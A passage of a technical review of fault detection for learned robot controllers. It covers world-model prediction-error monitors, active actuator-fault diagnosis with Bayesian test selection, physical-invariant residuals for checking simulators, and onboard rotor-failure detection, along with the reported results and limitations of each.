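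Policies make this worse because maximizing reward can lead them to states that the recordings don't cover. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a predictive model together with the policy. While the robot runs, a monitor compares predicted states with actual ones and treats a large average error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. The method assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the model is, since both learned from the same data. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but a large error could mean either that the robot has changed or that a healthy robot is somewhere new.

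Retraining can also hide a slow change by fitting the model to it, as the adaptive baselines for nuclear transmitters did. The engineer therefore needs a frozen copy of the model used in the safety proof for comparison.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that checks on individual samples can miss failures that build up from errors correlated over time. Its monitor, Sentinel, measures how much a policy's planned actions change from moment to moment, and separately checks whether the policy is acting consistently but making no progress. These checks concern the policy's behavior, so they could detect a failing task without revealing whether the dynamics model is wrong.

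### What physics and cheap data can offer

A monitor for a learned system doesn't have to be learned. The kinematic relations on the F-8 would still hold if a neural network flew the aircraft, and a robot arm's joint angles determine the position of its fingertip under any policy. Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025), in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, note that engineers often prefer physical models for estimating faults because large faults can take a system far from the data used to fit a model. Their test used a simulated chemical reactor.

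Developers of learned controllers also have more data for setting thresholds than aircraft makers do. Supporting the airliner limit on false alarms takes 300,000 healthy hours. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running 100 times faster than real time, could produce that many in three hours, although the result would apply only to the simulator. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would collect as many real hours in a month, but someone would still have to establish that the robots were healthy.

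### Finding an actuator fault that the policy hides

Direct tests of these ideas on learned controllers are recent and mostly simulated. One difficult case they have to cover is a fault triggered only by certain policy behavior. For example, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning monitors, includes a test that scales the system's movements only when the policy takes one chosen action.

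Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, simulated a more extreme case in which one actuator lost part of its strength, but the current policy didn't use it enough to reveal the damage. A later task might need that actuator, so the algorithm had to find the damage before receiving the task.

The algorithm chooses short test movements from a fixed library. For each test, let r be the observed response minus the response predicted for a healthy robot, and h the difference that a standard fault in the tested actuator would cause. The score

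S = r·h/|h|

measures how strongly the response points in the direction of that fault, like the failure signatures in the F-8 simulations. The algorithm sorts S into a few categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each actuator, or none, has failed. It picks the next test by the expected benefit for future tasks divided by the test's cost. A separate calculation estimates the actuator's remaining strength, and errors in it can't affect which actuator the algorithm blames.

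The algorithm then corrects the policy and calculates a lower limit for its performance on each possible task:

L = μ - σ√((1 - α)/α)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted total reward, and α is the permitted probability of falling short. With α = 0.1, the limit is three standard deviations below the mean. If L is too low for a task, the robot uses a fallback policy.

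Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven other ways of choosing tests, including random choice. All used the same library, budget and way of correcting the policy. The table shows the share of faults each method detected.

| Simulated robot | Random tests | Best of the seven alternatives | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
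| Hopper | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |

The new method's average detection delay was 12 percent shorter than that of the fastest alternative. This advantage came mainly from two of the six robots, and the method missed five out of six faults on the humanoid. It detected 20 percent of faults when the deadline allowed two tests and 48 percent when it allowed four.

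These figures count only trials with a real fault, so they don't show how often the method raises false alarms. The performance limits were also less reliable than a guarantee should be. In the main comparison, 15 percent of them were violated, and the rate rose to 27 percent in other simulators with fault severities that the calibration hadn't covered. The method assumes that at most one actuator has weakened, so it doesn't cover changes in the ground or the payload. The rule for choosing tests accounts for their cost but doesn't limit the states they may lead to, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between testing and safety.

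### Checking simulators with physical relations

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses physical relations, each of which gives a residual, to find errors in simulators for training policies. If a simulator gives each joint angle θ as a cosine and a sine, the two must satisfy cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The fingertip's position must agree with the joint angles, and without motors or friction the energy must stay constant.

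Fifteen faults were inserted into simulations of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and Reacher, a two-joint arm. The faults were wrong masses or lengths, a missing term in the equations of motion, too coarse a time step, and readings in the wrong order. Without noise, the residuals revealed all 15 faults and showed which relation each one violated, with no false alarms on two healthy simulations. Three general tests for differences between datasets each found 10 to 12 of the faults, and all three raised a false alarm when the only change was a healthy Acrobot's starting conditions.

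The physical relations mattered more than the statistics. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied one of the general tests to the residuals instead of the raw readings, it located 14 of the 15 faults. Even with noise of 0.001, a direct comparison of two simulators that started identically detected all 15, while the residual method detected 12. But the comparison couldn't identify which relation was violated.

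A second stage checks whether a change in one physical constant explains the violation. Without noise, it found the right constant in all seven cases where a single constant was wrong, but with noise of 0.001 it did so in only two. It can also report that no single constant fits, instead of choosing the least bad of several wrong models, and it did this correctly in seven other cases.

When the test treated pieces of the same Acrobot run as independent, its false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded the intended 1 percent, based on 500 comparisons between healthy simulations per setting. Treating each whole run as one sample corrected this. The method was also limited by numerical errors, which make the energy of a healthy simulation drift. At Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2 seconds, the drift is so large that the method misses even a 30 percent error in a mass. With the time step reduced to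 0.05 seconds, it could locate an error of 0.1 percent.

The same experiments show why good training results are weak evidence for a model. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained policies to swing up the Acrobot and added a reward based on its energy. With the correct model, the added reward raised a measure of reward over the whole training run from -147.8 to -91.3. With masses that were wrong by 10, 30 or 100 percent, the results were no worse, between -90.8 and -88.6. Only an error of 300 percent reduced the benefit, to -100.5. A developer who relied on training scores would therefore not have noticed that a mass was wrong by a factor of two. However, the simulator itself was correct in these runs, and theory predicts that this kind of added reward won't change the best policy, so the result doesn't prove that retraining would hide a change in a real robot.

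### Learned residuals and real flights

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested residuals from a learned model on PushT, a benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The data were 32-step sequences, 700 normal and 5,250 artificially disturbed. The simplest monitor, the root-mean-square prediction error, did best, scoring the disturbed sequence higher than the normal one in 98.2 percent of random pairs. A monitor that took the largest of several different signals did so in 95.7 percent. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, which would depend on the threshold. The paper adds that combining signals obscures whether a sequence contradicts the model or merely differs from recorded behavior.

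Tests on real vehicles have gone further with controllers that use physical models. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports flights through cluttered rooms and forests with failed rotors. The quadrotor detected the failure on board, and its path planner used the result. Because its controller calculated commands from a physical model that included the motors, the flights are evidence for fast onboard detection but not for monitoring a learned policy.
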